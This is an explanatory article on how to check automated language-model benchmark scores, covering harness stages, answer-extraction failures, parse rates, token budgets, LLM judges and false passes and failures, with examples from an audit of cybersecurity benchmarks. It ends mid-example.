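# Checking the validity of automated language-model benchmark scores: format compliance, false-positive audits and manipulation checks

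## What an evaluation harness measures, and why its scores need checking

A language-model benchmark is a set of test questions and a rule for marking the answers. An evaluation harness is software that sends each question to a model, marks the response, and combines the marks into a score such as "83% correct". Developers quote these scores when they release a model, leaderboards rank models by them, and organisations rely on them when choosing a model to deploy. A raw score is the score a harness reports before anyone has checked it.

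A raw score depends on the model, but also on how the prompt words the question, how long an answer the harness allows, which rule extracts the answer from the text, and how the final average treats answers that no rule could read. Often these choices move a score by a few points, but occasionally a single one moves it by more than eighty, and the resulting number looks no different from a sound one.

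### One question, from prompt to score

Two harnesses in current use are lm-evaluation-harness, which the non-profit research group EleutherAI maintains, and Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Both process a question in much the same stages.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) cites this question from RedSage-Bench, a large set of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity: how long is an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data? The options are (A) 84, (B) 52, (C) 60 and (D) 72 bytes.

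The harness first puts the question into a prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds every question. The template that Berriche and colleagues use for single-answer multiple-choice questions tells the model to reply with the option letter, gives the question and the options, and ends with the word "Answer:". Small errors can occur even at this step. Inspect automatically adds the letters A to D to the options, so UK AISI tells dataset authors to leave them out. Chat models also take their input in a chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. According to EleutherAI's *Entry Points*, lm-evaluation-harness leaves the chat template off by default and only prints a warning if "inst" or "chat" appears in the model's arguments.

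The harness then sends the finished prompt to the model, with settings that control generation. Temperature sets how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word); at temperature 0, it always chooses the most likely one. A token budget caps the length of the output, and a stop sequence is a string that ends the output when the model generates it. Suppose the model replies with one line that adds 20 and 32, and a second line that reads "Answer: B".

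An extractor then finds the final answer in that text. Berriche and colleagues publish one that searches from the last line upwards for "Answer:" followed by a letter. If it finds no match, it looks for a line that consists of a single letter, then a line that begins with one, then any A, B, C or D standing alone. Here the first rule matches, so the extractor returns B.

For a multiple-choice question, the scorer only has to compare the model's letter with the answer key. The key for the packet question has C, so the scorer records a zero for B. For a programming task, the scorer may be a test suite, and for open-ended answers it is often a second language model, known as an LLM judge.

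That zero is a mistake. The length field of an internet packet counts the header and data together (20 + 32 = 52), so B is the right option. Berriche and colleagues list the question among the confirmed errors in the benchmarks' answer keys.

Last, the harness combines the marks into an overall score. According to UK AISI's documentation, most of Inspect's built-in scorers report accuracy, the share of correct answers, with a standard error. If a benchmark has several tasks, someone must also decide how much weight each task gets. In one of the audit's runs, the open-weight model Qwen3.6 scored 88.8%, 83.7%, 85.4%, 81.4% and 90.1% on the five tasks of RedSage-Bench. Berriche and colleagues report the plain average of the five, 85.9%. But the last task has 10,000 questions and the others have 5,000 each, so counting every question equally gives 86.6% from the same answers and marks.

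### The score as a composition of stages

Berriche and colleagues write this chain as a formula, in which each stage takes the output of the one before it:

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

It reads from the inside out. The right-hand column lists the nine settings, or configuration fields, that their audit tracks.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the packet example | Configuration fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | dataset | the question, its options and the key, C | none |
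| P | prompt specification | the question inside its template | prompt template, chat formatting |
| m | the model under test | the model that replies | none |
| I | inference procedure | the two lines of text | decoding settings, token budget, stop sequences |
| E | extraction and scoring | B, then a zero | extraction rule, scoring rule, denominator policy |
| A | aggregation | the zero enters the average | aggregation rule |
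| S | reported score | the percentage | none |

The denominator policy determines which questions count toward the total, for instance whether an unreadable answer is marked wrong or excluded. Extraction and scoring share a letter in the formula, but it helps to keep them separate in practice because either can produce a zero. The extractor might miss the letter B, or the scorer might compare B with a wrong answer key. Inspect divides the steps slightly differently. An Inspect task combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer, as UK AISI describes, and the multiple-choice solver both builds the prompt and calls the model, so it covers P and I together.

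The model is only one input to S, so a statement such as "this model scores 80% on SecEval" is incomplete unless it also specifies the other stages of the evaluation. A gap between two models' scores reflects their abilities only if those stages treat both models alike, which identical settings do not guarantee.

A harness can report an accuracy score even when the model has answered no questions. This happened when Berriche and colleagues ran SecEval, a benchmark of 2,189 security questions, on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. SecEval's released code limits the model's output to five tokens, which is enough for a letter or two, but the Azure service they used to reach the model rejects any limit below 16, so every request failed. The evaluation code stored the error messages as answers, the extractor found stray letters from A to D in them, and the harness reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of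 16 tokens, the same model scored 81.4%.

The 0.3% score is indefensible, but other cases are harder to judge because both scoring methods are reasonable. An evaluator can let the model write an answer and then extract the option letter, or can check which option letter the model rates as the most probable next token (log-probability scoring). On RedSage-Bench, Google's Gemma-4 scored 45.7% by the first method and 86.6% by the second, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%. Qwen3.6 therefore leads by 40 points when the models write their answers, and Gemma-4 leads by 27 points under log-probability scoring. Berriche and colleagues decline to call either method better in general, and it is hard to see grounds for doing so.

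These are extreme cases. Across the eight models for which the two methods gave different results, the median difference was 2.8 points. But an error that affects one model much more than the others distorts comparisons because, unlike a uniform error, it does not cancel when one score is subtracted from another. Readers also can't tell from a benchmark's name which method an evaluator used. EleutherAI's *CLI Reference* documents a command-line suffix that switches a task's prompt format, so one dataset can yield several different measurements.

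### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute organised their audit around the formula. They examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions in total. The smallest, the security part of the general-knowledge test MMLU, has 100 questions, while RedSage-Bench has 30,000, or 62% of the total. In April and May 2026 they ran ten models on these questions: GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general open-weight models and four specialised cybersecurity models.

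For each benchmark, they reconstructed the pipeline twice, once from the paper and documentation and once from the released code, and noted where the two differed. When neither source specified a setting, they chose one and recorded it. They logged every raw output with its prompt, decoding settings and extraction rule. Then, wherever they could change one field without changing the others, they measured how much the score changed. They also built a common harness that standardises the nine fields across all eight benchmarks. The ranking of the models changed on every benchmark when they used this harness.

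The team identified 15 failure modes, which it defines as recurring features of the evaluation procedure that can change scores while the model stays the same. Two concern the dataset, three the prompt, three inference, four extraction and scoring, and three aggregation. The extraction and scoring failures include extractors that miss answers and denominators that leave out unreadable ones. The team checked every benchmark for every failure mode, 120 combinations in all, and found 34 instances. Every benchmark had at least two, and CTI-Bench, which tests the analysis of threat reports, had eight.

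The audit also measured how much of each pipeline an outsider could rebuild from the documentation. It checked nine fields in each of eight benchmarks, 72 in total. The documentation does not define 36 of these fields, and for another eight it describes different behaviour from the released code. An outsider therefore cannot reproduce 44 of the 72 fields (61%) from the documentation. The MMLU subset has one such gap, while RedSage-Bench and SecBench each have eight out of a possible nine. None of the eight benchmarks documents its stop sequences.

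One of the contradictions concerns CyberMetric, a set of security questions from which Berriche and colleagues scored 500. The CyberMetric paper specifies a sampling temperature of 1.0, but the released code sets no temperature, so the serving software's default applies. When the team compared the documented settings with temperature 0, the scores of eight of the ten models differed by three points or less. One security model, Primus-Merged, scored 17.2% at temperature 0 and 57.2% with the documented settings, mostly because more of its answers were in a form the harness could parse. Two careful teams could publish those two figures for the same model, one following the paper and the other the code, and both believe they had followed the benchmark.

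It is unclear how far the audit's numbers apply to other fields. The audit is a preprint by a single team, which chose cybersecurity partly because failures are unusually visible there. Public catalogues of vulnerabilities let anyone check many of the answers, and malformed answers are often easy to detect. Berriche and colleagues expect mechanical faults such as a clipped token budget to occur in other fields, but they did not test this. They also did not repeat runs of the same configuration to measure random variation in the scores, which could explain a difference of a point or two between separate generations, though not one of 81 points.

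### Re-scoring, re-generation and the need for raw outputs

An evaluator who suspects a fault can test for it by re-scoring or re-generation. Re-scoring applies a new extractor, scorer, denominator or averaging rule to saved outputs. Re-generation runs the model again under changed conditions, such as a different prompt or a larger token budget.

Re-scoring isolates the effect of a changed scoring rule because the text stays the same. Anyone with the files can repeat the calculation exactly, and it costs little unless an LLM judge does the scoring. Re-generation replaces the text, so the change in score also reflects any other differences between the two runs. A hosted model may itself differ between runs, because a provider may update it without changing its name. Berriche and colleagues therefore record a timestamp with every hosted run.

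The formula shows which method to use to check a given suspicion. Changes to E or A need only re-scoring, while changes to P or I need new outputs. Of the audit's 15 failure modes, eight could be diagnosed from stored outputs, five required new generations or a second way of querying the model, and two concern the questions and answer keys. GPT-5.4's failure on SecEval is one of the five, because no extractor can recover an answer from an error message. The cause was still obvious from the stored outputs, but an evaluator who had kept only the marks could not have explained the 0.3% score.

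The harness therefore has to save the raw outputs, and the two harnesses differ in what they keep. Inspect writes a log for every task by default. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log holds the task and model details, the generation settings, the aggregate results, any errors, and each question's input, output, target and score. If an evaluator later corrects a score by hand, Inspect keeps the original value and can record who changed it and why. By default, it saves the literal requests and responses between harness and model only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. An evaluator who needs a record of exactly what every request contained has to use the `--log-model-api` option.

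When run from Python, lm-evaluation-harness saves each question and output by default. On the command line, the evaluator has to add `--log_samples` and name an output path. Without those options, the results still include the model's arguments, generation settings, random seeds, code version and date. These details help someone repeat the run, but there are no saved outputs to re-score.

Both tools can also generate outputs without scoring them. The `--predict_only` option in lm-evaluation-harness saves outputs and computes no metrics. Inspect's `--no-score` option does the same, and its `inspect score` command later applies a chosen scorer to the finished log. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* recommends scoring separately while a scorer is under development. This is just as useful later if evaluators doubt the scorer, because `inspect score` can append the new scores to the old ones for comparison.

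### When a mark is wrong

A response is right or wrong, and a scorer marks it correct or incorrect, which gives four combinations. The examples here use the packet question and its faulty key.

| | Scorer marks it correct | Scorer marks it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Response is right** | true pass | false failure: the model answers B, 52 bytes |
| **Response is wrong** | false pass: the model answers C, 60 bytes | true failure: the model answers A, 84 bytes |

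A false pass is a wrong response that the scorer counts as correct, and a false failure is a right response that it counts as incorrect. A faulty answer key can produce either, depending on the model's response. Other faults mostly produce one kind of error. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* gives the example of a scorer that treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers, which can only cause false failures. GPT-5.4's 0.3% score on SecEval consisted entirely of false passes.

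The effect on the raw score is simple arithmetic. With n questions,

raw score − true share of right answers = (false passes − false failures) / n

The two kinds of error can therefore cancel out in the total score. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, or 70%, but the scorer fails 20 of the right answers and passes 20 of the wrong ones. The reported score is still 70%, although one mark in five is wrong. A second model also gets 140 right, but it formats its answers more tidily, so the scorer fails none of them. If the scorer still passes 20 wrong answers, the second model scores 80%. The ten-point gap between the models comes entirely from the marking. A total that looks accurate is thus weak evidence that the individual marks are correct, and an evaluator has to check for each kind of error separately.

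Other benchmark questions also have wrong keys, as the packet question does, though how many is unknown. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half the models with readable answers agreed on the same option against the key. An automated verifier with access to authoritative security sources checked 998 of these and found the key wrong in 238 cases and right in 653, with most of the rest uncertain. Human annotators reviewed 50 of the verdicts and confirmed 46. Because the team selected these questions for disagreement, the 23.8% with wrong keys does not directly estimate the error rate across the benchmarks. The results do show that a majority of models disagreeing with the key is a reason to check it, although the key is right more often than not.

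### Four questions to ask of a raw score

A validity layer is a narrow check that an evaluator adds to the raw score to test whether people are interpreting the score correctly.

The most basic check is whether the harness could read the answer. Evaluators usually measure this with the parse rate, the share of responses from which the extractor obtains a legal answer, whether right or wrong. The next check is whether the scorer passed the right answers and failed the wrong ones. To find out, an evaluator has to examine individual responses or feed the scorer answers already known to be right or wrong.

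Two questions remain when the evaluator varies the test, for example by rewording the prompt or reordering the options. The first is whether the change took effect. Psychologists call a test of this a manipulation check. For example, a researcher who tries to make participants anxious in order to study anxiety first confirms that they are anxious. The term does not refer to a search for cheating. Once the evaluator has confirmed that the change took effect, the second question is whether the score holds under the new conditions.

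The format check comes before the false-positive audit because an unreadable answer gives the evaluator no evidence about the scorer's judgement. A manipulation check is needed because a change to the test may never reach the model (a silent no-op). The score then stays the same, and without the check the evaluator could mistake this for perfect stability.

### Reliability and construct validity

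Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Construct validity is how well it measures the ability it claims to measure. Berriche and colleagues study reliability but not construct validity. They note that valid evaluation requires reliability, but that reliability alone is not enough.

Rerunning a benchmark with the same pipeline can reproduce an error instead of revealing it. GPT-5.4 would score 0.3% on SecEval on every rerun, because the same requests would fail in the same way. The score is perfectly reliable in the narrow sense that it repeats. The fault appears only when somebody repeats the measurement with a different pipeline that serves the same purpose equally well, and the audit mostly tests this broader kind of repeatability.

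A benchmark score can be computed correctly and still not measure the ability the evaluator cares about. Berriche and colleagues had four language models sort a sample of questions from eight benchmarks into those that test recall and those that require analysis. In four of the benchmarks, more than 95% of the questions tested recall. A model could earn the same score on such a benchmark under every reasonable pipeline, with every answer readable and marked correctly, and the evaluator would still know little about whether the model can work out who was behind an attack.

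What counts as an error also depends on the ability a benchmark is meant to test. Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight benchmarks was meant to test format compliance, which is whether a response has the form the prompt asked for. A zero for a right answer in the wrong form is therefore a false failure on these benchmarks, though it could be the correct mark on a test of how well a model follows instructions.

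## Checking whether the answers could be read

An extractor can miss an answer that a person would see in the model's text. Many harnesses then record a zero, the same score as a wrong answer. Before interpreting a raw score, an evaluator counts the responses the extractor could parse, finds out why it failed on the others, fixes the cause and scores the responses again.

### Computing the parse rate

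The denominator of the parse rate is the number of questions sent, so failed requests lower it. A legal answer is, for example, a letter from A to D for a four-option question or a number for a sum.

The evaluator should define in advance what counts as a readable answer, because a loose definition hides failures. The extractor that Berriche and colleagues publish returns the last line of the response if none of its rules matches, whatever that line contains. A harness that counts any returned text as an answer would report a parse rate near 100% even on gibberish. The harness has to compare the returned text with the allowed letters before counting it as an answer.

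Each model and task also needs its own parse rate. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and the extractor reads all 10,000 responses on one and none of the 500 on the other. The pooled parse rate is 10,000 / 10,500 = 95.2%, just above the 0.95 threshold used later for the verdict, even though the smaller task produced no usable data.

Differences in parse rate, the share of answers that could be read, matter most when a test is meant to compare models. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) ran four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and MedQA, a medical benchmark. On MMLU, the parse rate rose with model size: 87.6%, 89.7%, 93.1% and 94.6%. On MedQA, it rose from 94.8% to 99.4%. If unreadable answers count as wrong, part of the large model's lead on MMLU comes from more readable formatting.

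### Sorting the failures by cause

When a model's parse rate is low, the evaluator can usually find out what to fix by reading the raw outputs. Failures tend to repeat, so reading a few dozen invalid responses per model is often enough to find the main cause.

| Cause | What the log shows | Repair | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| API error | an error message in place of an answer | correct the request | re-generate |
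| Truncation | output that ends at the token limit, often mid-sentence | raise the token budget | re-generate |
| Stop sequence | empty or very short output that ended normally | remove the stop sequence | re-generate |
| Prompt placeholder | output that copies or continues the instructions | reword the prompt | re-generate |
| Refusal | a statement that the model will not answer | none, unless a provider's filter blocked the request | count separately |
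| Free-form answer | an answer that a person can see | change the extractor | re-score |

The causes are easiest to check in the order the table lists them. Software can find API errors from the status code and truncated outputs from the finish reason, a label the service returns for why the output ended. Outputs cut off by a stop sequence are harder to spot because some services give them the same label as outputs that ended naturally. Finding the remaining causes requires a person to read the outputs.

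**API errors.** The harness should set failed requests aside before it runs any extractor. Otherwise it can score error messages as answers, as happened with GPT-5.4 on SecEval, where six or seven of the 2,189 error messages contained the right letters by chance. The service rejected these requests because the five-token budget was below its minimum, so the model never ran and no answer was truncated. The evaluator only had to raise the budget to that minimum. To fix truncation, an evaluator has to find out how long the model's answers run.

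**Truncation.** Garg and Sagtani limited MMLU answers to 256 tokens and MedQA answers to 512, which cut off 65% of the MMLU responses and 57% of the MedQA responses. Yet the extractor failed on at most 12.4% of any model's MMLU responses, so more than half of all MMLU responses hit the limit and still yielded a letter. In some of these the model had presumably stated its answer early, but in others the extractor may have picked up a letter from unfinished reasoning. The parse rate counts both as successes, so evaluators need to report the truncation rate alongside it. Garg and Sagtani recommend a token limit that keeps truncation below 5%.

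The right token limit depends on the model. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, gave 53 models simple tasks such as adding or sorting lists of numbers. Microsoft's Phi-4 used 379 tokens per answer on average, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version trained to reason at length, used 6,781. In one of their tests with reasoning models, a limit of 1,024 tokens lowered accuracy from 72% to 44%. Using the same limit for every model therefore truncates some models' answers far more than others'. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do within 1,024 tokens should keep that limit and report the score as performance under it.

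The released code for RedSage-Bench uses a newline as a stop sequence, so the output ends at the first one. This works for a model that replies with a letter on a single line, but Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first and produces a newline before any answer. The harness therefore received empty outputs and reported 0.0% on all five tasks. After the repair, the model's average was 85.9%.

It is unclear how many of those 85.9 points came from removing the newline stop sequence alone. Berriche and colleagues also raised the token budget from 100 to 2,048 so that the reasoning could finish, and deleted the reasoning from the text before extracting the answer. In their main account they attribute the gain to all three changes, but in one worked example they describe the stop sequence as the only difference between the runs. With only 100 tokens, removing the stop sequence might have just turned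 an empty response into a truncated one.

A score of exactly zero attracts attention. But if a model wrote out its reasoning only on the hardest tenth of the questions, the same stop sequence would lower its score by a few points, and the result would look ordinary.

**Prompt placeholders.** The CyberMetric prompt ends by telling the model to reply in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the chosen letter. Four of the ten models in the audit failed to follow this instruction. Foundation-Sec and Primus-Nemotron, both specialised security models, returned nothing on 490 and 401 of the 500 questions respectively. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder on 404, sometimes repeating "ANSWER: X" until it ran out of tokens. Primus-Merged continued the text of the instructions on 343.

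Foundation-Sec scored 1.0%, while the median for the unaffected models was 91.9%. These outputs contained no answers for an extractor to find. When Berriche and colleagues reworded the instruction and reran the models in their standard harness, Foundation-Sec scored 85.2% and Gemma-4 rose from 4.0% to 95.2%. The standard harness also changed other settings, so the wording may not explain the whole gain. The placeholder also helps explain why temperature mattered so much for Primus-Merged on this benchmark. The model tended to continue the instructions at temperature 0 and more often gave an answer with random sampling.

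A refusal can be readable and still contain no answer, and rerunning the question in a different format may not change it. A provider's content filter can also block a request, and the log may then contain an error instead of a refusal. Berriche and colleagues switched off the provider's filters for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 because questions about malware and exploits could have triggered them. That is sensible for a test of knowledge, but a customer who uses the same model with the filter on may get fewer answers than the score suggests. Evaluators should count refusals separately and state whether a filter was active.

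Any fix to the prompt or generation settings should apply to every model in the comparison. Some evaluators instead ask a model again whenever its answer is malformed. This gives extra attempts to models that make formatting errors, so the results should include the number of retries.

### Answers that a person can see and a rule cannot

Free-form answers, the remaining cause in the table, can be very common even in large models. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks. They asked each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, then extracted the answers with patterns adapted from lm-evaluation-harness. On open-form mathematics, Meta's Llama-3 70B produced unreadable output more than 60% of the time and Qwen-3 32B about 20% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, many of the mid-sized and large models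 had almost no such failures.

The team then compared the scores from these patterns with the verdicts of a large language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time in a check of 3,212 annotations. The table gives the difference in percentage points for four of the models. The figures in brackets are the parts due to failed extraction and to errors in comparing the extracted answer with the key, in that order.

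| Model | Multiple choice | Answers from a passage | Open-form mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | −0.9 (−2.6, +1.7) | −23.9 (−18.1, −5.8) | −11.9 (−11.1, −0.8) |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1 (−1.1, −0.1) | −18.4 (−0.1, −18.3) | −30.4 (−29.0, −1.4) |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.1 (−0.1, +0.2) | −28.7 (0.0, −28.7) | −10.8 (−1.1, −9.7) |
| Qwen-3 32B | −23.8 (−0.5, −23.3) | −25.1 (0.0, −25.1) | −10.3 (−2.6, −7.7) |

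Llama-3 70B lost 29.0 points in mathematics because answers could not be extracted from more than 60% of its responses. Presumably, fewer than half of those responses contained a right answer. The failure rate is therefore an upper limit on the points a model loses to bad parsing, and finding the actual loss requires reading the responses.

The reverse also happens. The extractor read practically all of Gemma-3 27B's answers from passages, yet the model still lost 28.7 points. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute many such losses to wordy answers that followed the format but did not match the reference text. Qwen-3 32B lost 23.3 points in the same way on multiple-choice questions and fell 18 places in the ranking. Some of these losses may come from the definition of a legal answer. If a model writes "Final answer: B, 52 bytes", a pattern that accepts any text after the colon counts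 it as read, and the comparison with "B" then fails. A definition that accepts only a single letter would have reported a parsing problem. (Errors in marking answers that the extractor did read are a matter for the audit of passes and failures.)

Frontier models also make formatting errors. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the unpublished problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest in which students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. Each response had to list its answers, and the scorer compared them with the key by position. A missing or extra line could therefore cause every later answer to be marked wrong.

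The team wrote a short script that removed formatting marks and item labels and unpacked lists written in JSON, a common data format. The script raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 61.0 to 75.1 and that of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, from 30.5 to 45.0. Each score is the geometric mean of the exact-match rate and chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters an answer shares with the key, so it isn't a percentage of correct answers.

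The clean-up script also changed the ranking. Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from 49.6 to 56.4 and overtook GPT 5.6 Sol, which stayed at 52.2. The team sent the two best frontier models to the olympiad's human jury, so the clean-up determined whether the jury marked Gemini or GPT. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol both went from having the expected line format on 92.9% of the tasks to having it on 100%, but only Claude's score rose, by 14 points. A compliance rate is evidently a poor guide to how much a repair will change the score.

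Sánchez and colleagues tuned their script on an older set of olympiad problems. This is a good precaution, because someone who writes extraction rules while looking at the test outputs can easily end up favouring the models whose outputs they read.

### What each extraction method misreads

Evaluators have five main ways to get a model's answer: matching a strict pattern, trying a series of looser patterns, comparing the probabilities of the options, using constrained decoding, and having a second language model read the response.

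RedSage-Bench allows a direct comparison of several of these. Its released code applies three rules to each response. Exact match requires the whole output to equal the key, prefix match only requires it to begin with the key, and a regular expression (a search pattern for text) looks for an option letter. Berriche and colleagues applied all three to the same stored outputs. The table also includes their log-probability scores. Its last column gives the average from their standard harness, in which the models answered again and a language model read the responses. GPT-OSS is an open-weight model from OpenAI, and RedSage-Qwen3 is a security model.

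| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Regular expression | Log-probability | New outputs, read by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 | not available | 90.1 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 85.1 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 73.8 | 75.1 |
| Gemma-4 | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 | 26.7 | 84.7 |

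Strict patterns mostly err by marking correct answers wrong. Primus-Merged often gives the right letter and then continues in prose, so it scores 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match. GPT-5.4 scores 90.7% under both. The benchmark does not specify which of the three rules is official, and someone who used exact match would conclude that Primus-Merged knows almost nothing about cybersecurity.

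The harness from EleutherAI reports a strict and a flexible result for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The reference solutions end with four hash marks and the answer. The strict filter looks for a number directly after those marks, while the flexible filter takes the last number anywhere in the response. Suppose the question asks for the price of nine boxes at two dollars each, and the model replies:

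"Nine boxes at 2 dollars each come to 18 dollars."

The strict filter finds no hash marks and returns an invalid answer, so the model gets a zero. The flexible filter returns 18, which is correct. But if the model writes "#### 18" and adds, "That is the price for all 9 boxes," the strict filter returns 18 and the flexible filter returns 9. The flexible filter can also pass a wrong answer. If the model answers 16 and then adds that a friend got 18, the filter returns 18 because it is the last number. A large gap between the two scores is a reason to read the outputs, but neither score is automatically right.

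**A cascade** tries the strictest pattern first and moves to looser ones if that fails. Srivastava and colleagues look for an answer inside LaTeX's "boxed" command, then for phrases such as "The answer is", then in code blocks, and finally apply task-specific rules. They developed the cascade from more than 5,000 responses and report a 98.7% success rate. They also check that the extracted number is not just repeated from the question. This matters in their tasks because a model asked for the largest number in a list will often repeat the list.

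The looser rules near the end of a cascade are more likely to extract an answer the model didn't give. One rule in the extractor from the cybersecurity audit accepts any line that begins with a letter from A to D, unless a bracket follows the letter. Applied literally, the published pseudocode would return B for a response that begins with "Because" and contains no clearer answer, and A for a refusal that begins with "As". A later rule converts the text to capitals before it looks for a single letter, so the article "a" can become option A.

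Repeated answer options cause a similar problem. One question in SECURE, another of the cybersecurity benchmarks, is which incident involved attackers who used a rogue controller to take over emergency systems. The correct answer is B, the Dallas siren incident of 2017. Primus-Merged first repeated the four options, and the extractor, which took the first letter it found, returned A. On this task the model gave an explanation or a repeated list instead of an option in 950 of 1,072 responses. The parse rate did not reveal the problem because the extractor still obtained a legal answer from such responses.

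Position also matters for longer answers. CTI-Bench asks models for a CVSS vector, a string that encodes the severity of a software vulnerability, and the prompt tells them to put it on the last line. The benchmark's own extractor takes the last vector anywhere in the response, while the extractor from a related benchmark, AthenaBench, searches only the final line. Berriche and colleagues applied both to the same outputs. Where at least one extractor found a vector, their results differed 30.4% of the time. The rate was 0% for GPT-5.4 and 96.5% for Primus-Merged. In one 32-line response, Primus-Merged gave the right vector and then wrote about something else until the end. The final-line rule rejects this response because it didn't follow the instructions, while the other rule accepts it because it contains the answer.

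Log-probability scoring needs no extractor, so its parse rate is always 100%. But its scores are misleading for a model that would not have answered at the point where the probabilities are measured. GPT-OSS scored 26.7% on RedSage-Bench, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When it could write a full response and a language model read the result, it averaged 84.7%. This is probably because GPT-OSS normally reasons before it answers, so the letter probabilities at the start contain little information. Log-probabilities are also unavailable for many hosted models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the services that the audit used.

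**Constrained decoding** blocks every token that would break the required format, so the model can only produce output in that format. This makes the parse rate useless as a warning, because a model that would have refused, or admitted that it didn't know, still has to choose a letter. It can also lower accuracy if the format leaves no room for reasoning. Tam, Wu and colleagues reported such losses in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), though the models they tested are now several generations old.

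Newer evidence comes from the linguistics challenge, where 46 teams submitted small models that had to run on a single graphics card. Ten teams had runs both with and without structured JSON output, and the runs with it scored 4.66 points lower on average. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison mixes models that were only told to write JSON with any that were forced to, and the teams changed other things between runs. A common compromise is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final line.

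**A second language model** can follow the text of a response and ignore letters that appear only in passing. In the cybersecurity audit, GPT-5.4 served as extractor and judge in a single call. Its instructions were to copy the tested model's final answer and not to infer or improve one. In one case, Llama-3.3 was asked to name the category of a software flaw. It mentioned the right one, CWE-79, then argued for several others without settling on any. The judge recorded that there was no answer, whereas a rule that takes the last code in the text would have returned one.

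The judge can also misread responses. The audit's prompt shows it the correct answer before it extracts the response's answer, which could bias it towards finding the correct one in an ambiguous response. Extracting the answer in one call, without the correct answer in the prompt, and marking it in a second would remove this risk but roughly double the number of calls.

The choice of judge also matters. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, agreed with the reference verdicts on only 50.2% of MMLU responses, compared with 88.1% for regular expressions and 98.6% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3. The team's own text classifier, with 210 million parameters, reached 98.5% after training on about a million labelled responses. The same large model supplied both the training labels and the reference verdicts, so part of the classifier's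 score reflects how well it imitates that model.

### The judge's own format

A judge's reply also has to be parsed. In the audit, the judge had to return its answer, a verdict and a short reason as JSON, which the harness then parsed. Across 486,620 calls, the format was valid in effectively all multiple-choice cases and 99.99% of open-ended ones. The judge extracted an answer from 99.98% of multiple-choice responses and 97.87% of open-ended ones.

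Valid JSON can still contain the wrong kind of answer. One task in SECURE has true-or-false questions, but the judge's instructions specified an option letter, which made some of its raw verdicts wrong. The problem showed up when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same responses. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of all verdicts, but their agreement on this task was lower (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). Berriche and colleagues corrected the mismatch before computing any scores.

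The audit's harness drops a question if the judge returns an error, because that error isn't evidence about the model under test. It keeps the question if the model's own response is unreadable. An evaluator who logs both cases as "no answer" can't treat them differently later.

### Numbers and letters in other languages

Extractors written for English can fail in other languages even if the model follows the instructions exactly. In German, "1.250" usually means one thousand two hundred and fifty, and "3,5" means three and a half. A scorer that deletes commas before comparing numbers turns "3,5" into 35. This usually produces a false failure, but it produces a false pass if the key is 35. French writers often separate thousands with a space, so a pattern that matches only unbroken digits may return only the last three. In Indian notation, one hundred thousand is 1,00,000, which a pattern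 that requires groups of three digits will reject.

The characters may also differ from those the extractor expects. A pattern that searches for the digits 0 to 9 will miss the digits that many Arabic texts use. The Cyrillic letters А, В and С look like the Latin letters A, B and C but have different codes, so an extractor can reject a Russian response that looks correctly formatted on screen. A rule that looks for "Answer:" finds nothing if the model translates the word or uses the wide colon common in Chinese.

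An evaluator should compute the parse rate separately for each language and convert digits and look-alike letters to a standard form before extraction. Interpreting separators also requires setting the language in the extractor, because "1.250" can mean either 1250 or 1.25. Specifying a number format in the prompt reduces this ambiguity, but the score then also depends on whether the model follows that instruction.

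### Validating an extractor by hand

A looser extractor recovers right answers that a strict one misses, but it also returns letters from responses that contain no answer. It therefore produces fewer false failures but more false passes, and the balance between them depends on how many responses contain no answer.

Suppose a model is given 1,000 four-option questions and answers 800 in the required format, 160 in free form, and 40 not at all. If 80% of both the formatted and free-form answers are right, the model has answered 768 questions correctly. A strict extractor reads only the 800 formatted responses and reports a score of 64.0%, with 128 correct free-form answers marked wrong (false failures). A loose extractor reads all 960 answers correctly but also returns a stray letter for each of the 40 responses without an answer. If those letters are unrelated to the answer key, about ten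 will match it by chance, raising the reported score from 76.8% to 77.8%.

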